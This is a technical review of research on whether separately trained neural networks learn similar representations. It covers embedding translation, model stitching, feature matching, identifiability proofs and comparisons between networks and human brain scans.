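Identifying one passage among 8,192 takes log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits. Near-perfect matching therefore shows that the two embeddings share at least about 13 bits of information about which passage they encode. An embedding can carry far more, and much of the rest might differ between the two models.

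These experiments also don't show that the models discard the same information. Jha and colleagues tried to reconstruct 50 company emails from translated embeddings. For some pairs of models, another language model classified up to 80% of the reconstructions as revealing something about the original email. This criterion was lenient, but the result suggests that the embeddings keep much of the text. If both models keep much of a passage, it is less surprising that their embeddings can be translated.

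Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, studied a harder case, in which the two models encode collections of texts that overlap only partly. They grouped pairs of texts by their distance in one model and compared those distances with the distances in the other. On one dataset, the correlation was above 0.8 for close pairs but near zero for distant pairs. Correlations within a narrow range of distances are naturally lower than correlations over all pairs, so the near-zero correlation doesn't mean the models' large-scale arrangements are unrelated.

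Chen and colleagues concluded that a single map for the whole space is unreliable in this setting. Their method starts with 15 to 30 known pairs as landmarks, locates other vectors by their distances to nearby landmarks, and turns confident matches into new landmarks. With 15 known pairs, it found over 90% of the links between a Mistral model and an OpenAI model on one set of texts.

They also give a theoretical reason for the agreement at short range. It applies to contrastive models, which learn to place two versions of the same text close together and to spread other texts apart. Let the matrix G describe how much a model stretches small differences around an input. In their simplified account, training minimises

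c · tr(G) − (λ/2) · log det(G),

where tr(G) is the sum of G's diagonal entries and det(G) is its determinant. The first term measures how far apart the two versions end up, and the second rewards spreading. The minimum is at G = (λ/2c) · I, where I is the identity matrix, so the model stretches every direction equally. Short distances in two such models then differ only by the constant factor √(λ₁/λ₂). The proof assumes, however, that different inputs always have different vectors. It explains why models that discard nothing arrange nearby inputs alike, but not why two models would discard the same things.

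Researchers have also used unpaired rotations to translate between embeddings of different people's brain scans, as *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports.

### Pictures and words

Matching pictures to words without pairs is harder, because the networks were trained on different kinds of data. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried it with 33 vision models, 27 language models and four datasets. For each class of objects, they averaged the vectors of its pictures and, separately, those of its descriptions. They then searched for the pairing that made the distances among the picture averages best match those among the text averages. For example, if "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "airplane" in both models, that helps identify all three.

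Ten classes can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, and a leading commercial solver failed on problems with fewer than 30 classes. With a better search method, Schnaus and colleagues matched many sets of classes with accuracy well above chance. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of classes, so they also developed a way to select sets that were likely to match well. Koepke and colleagues have pointed out that the datasets were also restricted, and included CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have only 100 classes each.

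The experimenters' averaging removed whatever distinguishes one picture of a dog from another, so the result can't show that the networks would have discarded the same details themselves. Schnaus and colleagues also checked that shuffling the correct pairing reduces the similarity between the two models. They note that this holds even for networks with random weights, so the agreement isn't entirely learned.

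In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on captioned images, including CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA. Each model has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, and training makes the dot product f(x) · g(y) large when caption y belongs to image x. After subtracting the averages, they fitted a rotation Q to align two models' image vectors, and the same Q also aligned their text vectors. A map fitted to images could easily have failed on texts, because the two occupy separate regions of each model's space.

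This follows if the two models give every picture and caption the same score. Let f′ and g′ be the second model's encoders. If f′(x) = Q f(x) for every picture, then

f(x) · g(y) = Q f(x) · g′(y) = f(x) · Qᵀg′(y).

If the image vectors span the whole space, this holds for every picture only if g(y) = Qᵀg′(y), which means g′(y) = Q g(y).

Gupta and colleagues also explain why the scores should agree. In the ideal case, training makes the score equal, apart from scaling and a constant, to the pointwise mutual information

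log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))],

which measures how much more often a picture and a caption occur together than they would by chance. Two training sets selected from the same underlying distribution give the same value, up to a constant, if the selection treats pictures and texts independently. A filter that kept only well-matched pairs would violate this assumption.

The ideal case nearly meets the conditions of the natural latents theorem. In that case, the model's score determines the probability of every caption, and the score depends on the picture only through f(x), so f(x) mediates between picture and caption. If the text vectors span the space, two pictures with the same caption probabilities must also have the same f(x), so f(x) discards everything in the picture that is irrelevant to the caption. Two ideal models would therefore keep the same information about the picture. The redundancy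 condition could still fail, because a caption rarely determines everything that the picture implies about possible captions.

Real models only approximate this, since their scores are bounded and their vectors have limited dimensions. Gupta and colleagues tested the map on five benchmarks, and about 30% of the data was enough to fit it reliably. Nearest-neighbour classification was as accurate with translated image vectors as with the target model's own. The text test was coarser than passage matching, because each translated prompt had to be matched to the right class among the benchmark's class names. Like the passage-matching results, it shows that the models share enough information to identify an item, but not what information they discard.

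*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* proves a related result for joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn from pairs of inputs treated as views of the same thing. If two models receive different kinds of data about the same world, and their pairs connect the same states of that world, then under suitable training their representations match up to a rotation. The condition on pairs matters because the pairs largely determine what a model learns to ignore. For example, a model whose pairs show the same dog in different lighting will tend to ignore lighting, while one whose pairs show different dogs will tend to ignore the differences between individual dogs.

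### Stitching networks together

In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B through a small trainable layer, often a linear map. They train only the joining layer, usually to reduce the error in B's final output. If the combination works nearly as well as B, A's representation contains what B's later layers need, in a form that a simple map can extract.

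Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), later researchers found they could stitch together networks trained in different ways on the same task with little loss of performance. This seemed to suggest that all successful networks learn functionally similar representations.

The three-bit example shows a weakness in that inference. Network A stores (c, a), network B stores (c, b), and B's later layers only need to output c. A joining layer that passes on c and ignores a gives perfect results, although each network has a bit that the other lacks. Stitching in the opposite direction would also succeed. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* calls the usual test one of forward compatibility because it checks only the effect on later outputs. The test can miss differences in what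 the networks discard, that is, in which inputs each network represents identically.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu raise a stronger objection in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), which Koepke and colleagues cite as showing that networks can agree in function even when their internal representations are misaligned. Networks trained to use different visual cues for the same task can also be stitched together, so stitching makes them appear misleadingly similar.

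Suppose every training picture shows either a red circle or a blue square. Network A has learned to detect colour and network B has learned to detect shape. A joining layer can turn A's "red" into B's "circle" and A's "blue" into B's "square", and the stitched network will classify all of these pictures correctly. But if the picture shows a blue circle, A detects blue, the joining layer converts this to "square", and the stitched network gives a different answer from B.

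In the original pictures, colour and shape determine each other, so by the theorem's standard they are the same latent. The stitching result is correct for those pictures, but it is a mistake to assume that it applies to others. A useful stitching test therefore has to include inputs for which the possible cues give different answers.

Stitching can also succeed between layers that should have little in common. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another and got high accuracy. They suspect that the joining layer finds vectors that differ from those the second network normally receives but lead to similar outputs. For instance, if a late layer already contains the answer, the joining layer only has to find some input that makes the second network give that answer.

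A stricter alternative is direct matching, which fits the joining layer to reproduce B's own vectors instead of B's final answers. In the three-bit example, direct matching would recover c but leave a large error for b, revealing the difference between the networks. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects stitching with similarity scores by showing that a measure of alignment gives an upper bound on the stitched network's error. However, low stitching error doesn't imply high similarity. In the three-bit example, stitching works perfectly for reporting c even when the CKA is only 0.01.

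### Matching single neurons and features

A translator can combine every number in a vector, so it may work even if no part of one network corresponds to a single part of another. Matching individual neurons or features is more demanding. Researchers may count two as a match if they respond to the same inputs or correspond to nearly the same direction in the activations. Either definition needs a cut-off, and a stricter one gives fewer matches.

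Dravid and colleagues (2023) found "Rosetta Neurons", units that represent similar visual concepts in vision models with different architectures, tasks and training data. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared three ways of mapping one vision network to another: linear maps, rotations, and pairings of individual neurons. Rotations aligned the networks almost as well as linear maps. Pairing neurons scored lower, but still well above chance. If the networks' axes were arbitrarily rotated relative to each other, pairing neurons should do little better than chance. Some individual neurons therefore seem to have counterparts, although much of the shared structure is spread across many neurons.

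Kapoor and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet photographs with 17 altered versions of those photographs. The early layers of different networks remained about as similar to each other as they were on ordinary photographs, but the later layers diverged more as the pictures became less familiar. Later layers are more specific to the task, so a correspondence between them on ordinary photographs might not hold on unusual ones.

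Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for matching features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If these features were the network's real units, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. In one experiment on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features in each autoencoder were shared across seeds.

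The pattern held in several layers of three language models. An older autoencoder design that penalizes total feature activity was more stable than designs that keep only the few strongest features for each input. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the network uses.

If 70% of features fail to match even when the activations are identical, a similar failure rate between two networks needn't mean that the networks differ. Researchers need to know how often features recur within one network to judge whether a low match rate between networks is surprising.

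In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unmatched features aren't necessarily errors. Across several models and autoencoder designs, they estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one would appear in an independently trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Removing an unstable feature had little effect, and most unstable features responded to rare surface details of the text.

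In a synthetic example, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that autoencoders can find the same small subspace but divide it into different features. Suppose a network represents the months as points around a circle. One autoencoder might cover the circle with features centred on January, April, July and October, while another uses February, May, August and November. None of the features match, but either set could determine the month, so the two sets would be equivalent under the natural latents theorem. The mismatch is a problem only for the stronger claim that the activations determine a single correct list of features.

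Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare different networks. They propose that each input has a set of attributes, such as "animal" or "outdoors", and that every network represents the input as a weighted sum of directions for those attributes. The attributes depend only on the input, while the directions and weights depend on the network. This would explain why networks agree about close neighbours, which share many attributes, but disagree about exact distances. In support, they found that vision and language models were often more similar when compared by their sparse features than by their original activations.

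That comparison measures how similarly the networks' sparse features arrange the inputs, so individual features don't have to match. It also provides little evidence that the networks discard the same information. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations with only small errors, so the sparse features kept most of what distinguished the original representations. The similarity may be higher mainly because the sparse features describe the same activations in a way that gives more weight to the attributes they share.

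## Networks that predict alike but represent differently

The natural latents theorem assumes that two agents agree about the observables. Networks with similar representations often make similar predictions too, so the similar predictions alone might explain the similar representations. For the last layer of many common models, equal predictions imply equal representations, up to a linear map. If the predictions are only nearly equal, the representations can be very different, and the training method becomes important.

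### Exactly equal predictions

A language model predicts the next token in two steps. It first turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x) with M numbers, which is its last layer. It then takes the dot product of f(x) with a vector g(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores (called logits) into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Many image classifiers have the same form, with classes in place of tokens. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give every y the same probability for every x, then f(x) = A f′(x), where f′ is the second model's last layer and A is a fixed invertible matrix. The models can have any architecture before the last layer.

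The proof is short. In the ratio of two probabilities the sum cancels, which leaves

log [P(y | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

The second model gives the same ratio, so each token y yields one linear equation relating f(x) to f′(x). Suppose M tokens have linearly independent difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀). Let L be the matrix with these vectors as columns, and let L′ be the second model's matrix for the same tokens. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x), and the matrix (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same for every x.

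The proof needs a diversity condition, which requires that M such tokens exist and that the vectors f(x) span all M dimensions. If the difference vectors all lay in a plane in three-dimensional space, the component of f(x) perpendicular to that plane could take any value without changing the predictions. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) treats diversity as a condition on the model, not on the data. The condition requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, but a classifier with ten classes and hundreds of dimensions doesn't.

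This result is stronger than a match up to relabelling, because any linear probe that works on one model has a counterpart that works on the other. It also doesn't require mediation or redundancy. But it is less informative about the world than it looks, because under these conditions f(x) and the log-odds of the model's predictions determine each other. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about concepts that don't affect the next token, or about earlier layers.

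Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a version of CCA that first reduces each layer to its main directions of variation. The last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because models of different widths can't make exactly the same predictions. Under the diversity condition, the rank of a model's table of log-odds equals its width, M.

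### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained networks almost never make identical predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of two models of this kind can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map approximately relates their last layers.

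In a two-dimensional version of the construction, the label vectors g(y) point in different directions around a circle, and the inputs with each label cluster near that label's vector. The second model shuffles the labels around the circle and moves each cluster with its label, so "cat" might sit next to "dog" in the first model and next to "ship" in the second. If the label vectors are long, both models assign almost all the probability to "cat" when the input is a picture of a cat, and they differ only in how they divide the rest among the other labels.

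For example, the first model might give "cat" a probability of 0.9998, "dog" 0.000199 and "ship" 0.000001, while the second swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only 0.0015 bits, but the odds of "dog" against "ship" are 199 to 1 in the first model and 1 to 199 in the second. The proof of the exact result uses these odds for every label, however unlikely. When Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation found by CCA never rose above 0.001. The tiny-mixtures problem for natural latents has a similar cause, since KL divergence gives little weight to events to which a model assigns very low probability.

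Neighbour overlap could still be high in such a case. If each cluster moves as a rigid block and stays far from the others, every picture keeps its k nearest neighbours, as long as k is smaller than the number of pictures in each cluster. The overlap is then perfect even though the arrangement of the clusters has changed. Two networks with nearly equal predictions may therefore be more likely to group pictures into the same categories than to represent the same relations between those categories.

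Nielsen and colleagues also found shuffled clusters in trained networks. They trained image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another, between the cars and the horses. The two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the average CCA correlation was only 0.55. However, their predictions were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave very little room for ten classes. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

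A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, showed that a different measure of agreement does guarantee similar representations. Their logit distance compares the two models' centred logits for all labels, so unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. If d is the logit distance,

average CCA correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's logits in the weakest of their M directions. A small KL divergence also limits d, but only loosely. If no label ever has a probability below τ, then d² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With τ at one in a billion, that factor is about 1.7 trillion. The bound can't be improved much, so in practice a small KL divergence guarantees almost nothing about the representations.

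The follow-up tested this with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. The pictures showed birds of 33 classes, each with one of 33 labelled attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The researchers trained the teachers on classes and attributes, then trained students in different ways and tested whether a linear probe could recover the attribute from the last layer.

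| Network | Accuracy on class | Accuracy of linear probe on attribute | Average CCA correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than its teacher, but its attribute accuracy was barely above the 0.03 expected from guessing. This is a reason to doubt that a network contains human concepts just because it predicts well. However, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher, so the experiment doesn't compare students that matched the teacher's predictions equally well. And a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the attribute is missing.

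In practice, networks trained with the usual loss, which is closely related to KL divergence, often do have linearly similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something besides the loss must contribute to this similarity, perhaps the early stages of training.

### How training chooses between equivalent solutions

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies a case in which training alone makes representations agree. The model is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several trained matrices in turn. With two matrices, the hidden layer is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with TW₁ and W₂ with W₂T⁻¹, for any invertible matrix T, leaves the output unchanged but turns the hidden layer into TW₁x, which may be stretched or skewed. Infinitely many networks therefore make identical predictions, and nearly all of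 them have hidden layers with different geometry.

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. To a first approximation, using finite steps has the same effect as adding a small penalty on the squared gradients of individual examples. These gradients don't vanish even at the best solution, because the labels are noisy. The gradient for W₁ is larger when W₂ is large, and the gradient for W₂ is larger when the hidden activations are large, so the penalty favours a particular balance between the sizes of W₂ and the hidden activations.

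Ziyin and Chuang prove that this balance fixes the geometry of every hidden layer up to rotation and uniform scaling. The two networks can have different depths and widths. Each can also receive the inputs through a different invertible matrix, which is a simple model of seeing the same world through different senses.

For example, two networks, each with two trained matrices, are trained to output two independent lengths, x₁ and x₂, which have equal variance and equally noisy labels. Network A receives both lengths in metres, while network B receives x₁ in metres and x₂ in centimetres. With the gradient penalty, both hidden layers end up as (x₁, x₂), apart from rotation and scaling. With weight decay (a penalty on large weights) instead, network A's hidden layer is still (x₁, x₂), but network B's is (x₁, 10x₂). The linear CKA between them is then only 0.71, although both networks use the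 same two variables perfectly.

The gradient penalty also selects a solution in which the hidden layer stores nothing in directions that the next matrix maps to zero. In the three-bit example, a linear network trained to report c from (c, a) would discard a, even though keeping it wouldn't make the predictions worse. The natural latents theorem doesn't provide pressure to discard irrelevant detail, but training can supply some.

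The agreement is fragile. Ziyin and Chuang list six things that can break it:

- Weight decay makes the hidden layers depend on how each network receives its inputs, as in the example.
- Gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, has no gradient penalty, so differences between the networks' initial weights persist.
- Transforming the labels changes the representation, even though transforming the inputs doesn't.
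- A network may get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one.
- Each network's data may contain features that the other's lacks, and these may affect the labels.
- The aligned solution may lie in a part of the loss landscape too steep for SGD to settle in.

The proof also assumes that SGD reaches a minimum of the penalised loss and doesn't analyse how training gets there. It concludes that every layer of one network aligns perfectly with every layer of the other and with the other layers of its own network, which is much stronger alignment than anything seen in practice. The alignment is perfect because the middle layers only rotate their inputs, whereas the layers of a useful nonlinear network do much more. Ziyin and Chuang put the CKA of real models at around 0.2, compared with 1 in their model.

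Even so, their result shows that similar geometry does not imply a unique solution in the data. The data here allow infinitely many geometries, and the training procedure determines which one the networks learn. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the theorem first appeared, attributes such universal representations to the irreversibility of training.

### Repeated runs and different objectives

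Shi and colleagues, whose lattice ranks alignment tests by strength, also prove two theorems about which of them separately trained models will reliably pass. The first concerns a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. Two runs can again differ by an invertible matrix T yet produce the same outputs. Under gradient flow, the initial weights determine T. Weight decay removes the resulting differences in geometry, but more data can't.

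This is compatible with Ziyin and Chuang's result that weight decay breaks alignment, because the two results concern different comparisons. Shi and colleagues compare runs that receive the data in the same form. If networks A and B had both used metres, weight decay would have given them the same geometry.

Experiments on the autoencoder matched the main predictions. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size passed the tests on neighbours, distances or CKA, which had to be at least 0.99. With weight decay, pairs passed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. At those sizes, runs agreed reliably on which directions in the data to keep, with or without weight decay. The training procedure therefore affected how the autoencoders arranged the information they kept, but the data determined what that information was.

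The second theorem concerns two contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss. In a simplified world with finitely many inputs, models trained with either one learn the same relation between inputs but express it on different scales. If D is the squared distance between two inputs in the InfoNCE model, the squared distance in the spectral model approaches

2(1 − exp(−D / 2t)),

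where t is a constant called the temperature. With t = ½, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The order of the distances is the same, so the two models have identical neighbours, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they receive.

Models can need an enormous amount of data to agree on that order. In a simulated world of 256 inputs, the researchers checked whether pairs of models ranked all the distances among eight of the inputs in the same order. None of 96 pairs did with about 270 million examples, but 94 did with 17 billion, close to the number the theory had predicted. The theorem probably doesn't explain the gap between real vision and language models, because changes in distance that preserve the order accounted for almost none of it.

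Shi and colleagues tested both theorems on networks trained on CIFAR-5m, a large collection of small images. These networks don't meet the theorems' assumptions, and several predictions failed. In the tests of the first theorem, weight decay helped runs agree on distances, as predicted. But with 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, although the researchers had predicted that they wouldn't reliably agree. The theory could guarantee this agreement for at most 4.7% of the inputs. Starting from small weights, which should have made distances agree, worked less well than expected. These networks therefore agree on neighbours for reasons the linear theory doesn't capture, and the theory doesn't show whether those reasons lie in the data or in the training.

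### The same answers by different routes

Two networks can also give the same outputs with different internals, as Koepke and colleagues note, citing Kumar and colleagues (2025). In what Kumar and colleagues call a "fractured entangled representation", a network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces (fractured) and mixes up things that should be independent (entangled). If two softmax models have exactly the same outputs and meet the diversity condition, any such difference between them must lie before the last layer.

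Modular addition is a good test case because it is simple. Adding modulo 7 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 7, so 4 + 5 gives 2. Researchers reported different circuits in small networks trained on tasks like this, and later work argued that the circuits share a common algorithm. A calculation with two possible circuits shows that both descriptions can be right.

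Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, so that a has the angle θₐ = 2πa/7. One circuit multiplies coordinates to add the angles directly:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b,

with a similar formula for the sine. The result depends only on the answer, so 4 + 5 and 1 + 1 give the same hidden vector.

Another circuit adds the two points as vectors. The resulting vector points halfway between the two angles, or in exactly the opposite direction, so doubling its angle gives the correct answer. But the vector's length is 2|cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The pairs (1, 1), (4, 5), (0, 2) and (3, 6) all add up to 2 modulo 7, but their vectors have lengths of 2.00, 1.80, 1.25 and 0.45. This hidden vector determines which two numbers went in, though not their order.

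Both circuits place the numbers on a circle and find the angle of their sum, so at that level they use the same algorithm. But the vector-adding circuit keeps information that the angle-adding circuit discards. Its hidden layer therefore determines the other's but can't be recovered from it, just as Bob's (c, a) determines Alice's c. Both circuits must contain the answer as a latent because both output it. The task doesn't require them to keep the same additional information, and a similarity score for the two hidden layers would depend partly on what else each one keeps.

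### Evidence about training and evidence about the world

In the linear autoencoder, different runs kept the same information under every training procedure, but produced the same distances only under some. If this pattern holds more widely, shared information is better evidence about the data than shared geometry. Yet most similarity scores measure geometry. When two networks trained by similar methods have similar distances, this may be partly because SGD or weight decay led both to the same arrangement, out of many that would have predicted equally well.

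Similar geometry across networks would be stronger evidence about the world if it persisted when the training method changed. Researchers could train networks on the same data with different optimisers, penalties and starting weights, match their predictions closely (including the probabilities of unlikely outputs), and check which similarities remain. If a similarity disappeared when they removed weight decay, for instance, it would be better evidence about the effects of weight decay than about the world. Researchers would still need to test any remaining similarities on different data.

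## Comparisons between networks and human brains

Two networks may resemble each other because engineers built them from similar parts and trained them by similar methods. This explanation works less well for a resemblance between a network and a brain. A brain has a very different architecture, and a person learns to see over years of moving around and handling things, whereas most vision networks learn from still photographs. Brain recordings are also relevant to step 3 of the argument for shared concepts, because they can help show whether people also have the latents that networks share.

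### How researchers compare a network with a brain

Many of the studies below use the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) describes as the largest collection of brain scans of people viewing natural scenes. Eight people each viewed up to about 10,000 photographs, up to three times per photograph, and responded whenever they recognised one from earlier in the experiment. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The NSD scans divide the brain into cubes called voxels, which are 1.8 millimetres wide and contain many thousands of neurons each.

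With voxels in place of neurons, researchers can compute RSA or CKA between a brain and a network just as they would between two networks. The other common method is regression:

1. Run the photographs through the network and record the activations at one layer.
2. Using some of the photographs, fit a linear map from the activations to each voxel's response, with a penalty on large weights.
3. Use the map to predict the voxel's responses to the remaining photographs.
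4. Report the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses.

Testing on held-out photographs is essential because a layer often has more neurons than there are photographs, in which case a linear map can fit even random responses.

Even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1, because a voxel's response to the same photograph varies from one showing to the next. Suppose the responses to two showings correlate at r, and the noise in each is independent. A model that perfectly predicted the repeatable part of the response would correlate at √r with the response to a single showing. This limit is called the noise ceiling. If r is 0.25, the ceiling is 0.5, so a score of 0.4 is 80% of the maximum. Averaging the responses to three showings raises the reliability from r to 3r/(1 + 2r), which is 0.5 in this example, and raises the ceiling to about 0.71.

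A model that reaches the ceiling predicts everything repeatable about those voxels' responses to those photographs. It may still represent much that the brain discards, since the linear map can give zero weight to any of the model's neurons that don't help predict the responses.

### Dimensions that many vision networks share

Chen and Bonner used regression in the opposite direction, predicting networks from brains. They split each layer's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation ranked by variance. They first removed information about where in the picture each feature appeared. For each component, or dimension, they then computed two scores from 872 photographs that all eight people had seen:

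- Universality is the median correlation between the dimension and the predictions made from each of the other networks.
- Brain similarity is the mean correlation between the dimension and the predictions made from each person's visual cortex.

Most dimensions were close to zero on both scores, but a small minority were high on both. The table shows the rank correlation between the two scores, before and after controlling for each dimension's variance rank.

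| Networks | Dimensions | Correlation | Correlation after controlling for variance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with different random starts | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 with different training tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The correlation is highest for the untrained networks, so it isn't enough to show that learning leads networks to brain-like dimensions. Photographs have regularities that survive even random filtering. Better evidence is that the most universal dimensions of trained networks match the brain much more closely than those of untrained networks do. The trained networks' most universal dimensions also seem more meaningful. In a late layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions arranged pictures somewhat as a language model arranged their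 captions, with an RSA score of 0.37. The score was 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.05 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks.

Very few dimensions both matched the brain and appeared in only a few networks. This is expected if brain-like features come from something common to all the networks rather than from a particular architecture or task. The result doesn't show that the common factor is the structure of the world. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would share a "universal" dimension of no use to a brain, and that they tested only conventional networks trained on natural images.

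Keeping only the ten, or even five, most universal dimensions of each network hardly reduced the networks' similarity to visual cortex, measured by RSA, and slightly increased it for the trained networks. RSA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, and universal dimensions tend to be among them, so this result is weak evidence that brains and networks share only about ten latents. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that the visual information people's brains have in common is spread over far more dimensions, spanning nearly four orders of magnitude. Ten dimensions can therefore reproduce a network's usual RSA score while leaving out most of the dimensions that two people share.

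*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), a follow-up with 162 vision models, split representations into dimensions differently. Universal dimensions were easier for people to interpret and mostly distinguished between categories. They also predicted people's similarity judgements and neural activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition, better than model-specific dimensions did. This makes it less likely that Chen and Bonner's result depends on fMRI or on principal components. However, model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to each model's geometry, so even a model with many universal dimensions has a large model-specific component.

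Hosseini and colleagues (2024) looked for stimuli that networks represent similarly, rather than for shared dimensions. They grouped sentences and pictures by how similarly different networks represented them, then compared the networks with brains on each group. According to the summary in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), networks and brains diverged on the stimuli that the networks represented least similarly.

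This is what we'd expect if some inputs make a latent easy to recover and others leave it uncertain. Learners would agree more about a photograph of a dog in daylight than about a cluttered or ambiguous one, where their own biases have more influence. But the same result could arise if unusual stimuli are harder for every system. *Barycentric alignment* also argues that the field lacks a measure of agreement about single stimuli that is stable across large groups of models. Without one, a stimulus might count as "high-agreement" among one set of networks but not another.

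CCN (2025) held a debate between supporters and critics of universal representations at its conference on computational neuroscience. One question was whether features that networks don't share must also be misaligned with the brain. Chen and Bonner's results allow for some exceptions, since many dimensions had intermediate scores for both similarity across networks and alignment with the brain.

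### Capability and brain alignment in 630 models

If capable models converge on latents that people also have, better models should resemble brains more closely. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 594 vision models and 36 language models, using the NSD scans of the four people who had completed every session. The vision models received the photographs these people had seen, and the language models received one caption for each photograph. The similarity measure was a version of CKA that gives more weight to similar inputs. Each model's score was its average similarity to the best-matching 5% of 180 brain regions, measured about three quarters of the way through the model.

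Among language models, the correlation between brain alignment and an overall benchmark score was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.94). Among vision models, the correlation between brain alignment and ImageNet accuracy was 0.53 (0.47 to 0.59). A linear fit therefore accounts for about 78% of the variation in brain alignment among the language models and 28% among the vision models.

The language result is more interesting for natural latents because the people saw only the pictures and the language models received only the captions. Whatever the two share therefore comes close to meeting the redundancy condition, as in the comparisons of vision and language models. But the caption writers were looking at the pictures and presumably described what people tend to notice, so a better language model may only be extracting more of that description.

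The 0.89 also shouldn't be taken as evidence that language models process language as people do. The 2026 conference version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* notes that the scans record responses to images, so the language result concerns the meaning of visual scenes. Results from people processing language give less support for a continuing trend. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) found that the correlation between next-word prediction and brain alignment fades once models surpass human proficiency in language. Model size also did not reliably predict alignment after controlling for the number of features each model supplied to the comparison.

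This last control matters for the 630 models too, because larger language models are usually wider, which tends to raise the CKA expected by chance. Shen and colleagues compressed very wide layers before comparing them, but their methods don't include a correction for chance. Choosing the best-matching regions separately for each model raises scores further, and two models can then get the same score by matching different parts of the brain.

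Shen and colleagues also followed models during training. In one family of vision models, brain alignment reached about 85% of its maximum after 20% of training, while accuracy rose more slowly. In a family of language models, alignment levelled off after about 10% of training, when scores on two language tests were around halfway to their final values. The 2025 version suggests that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards capability.

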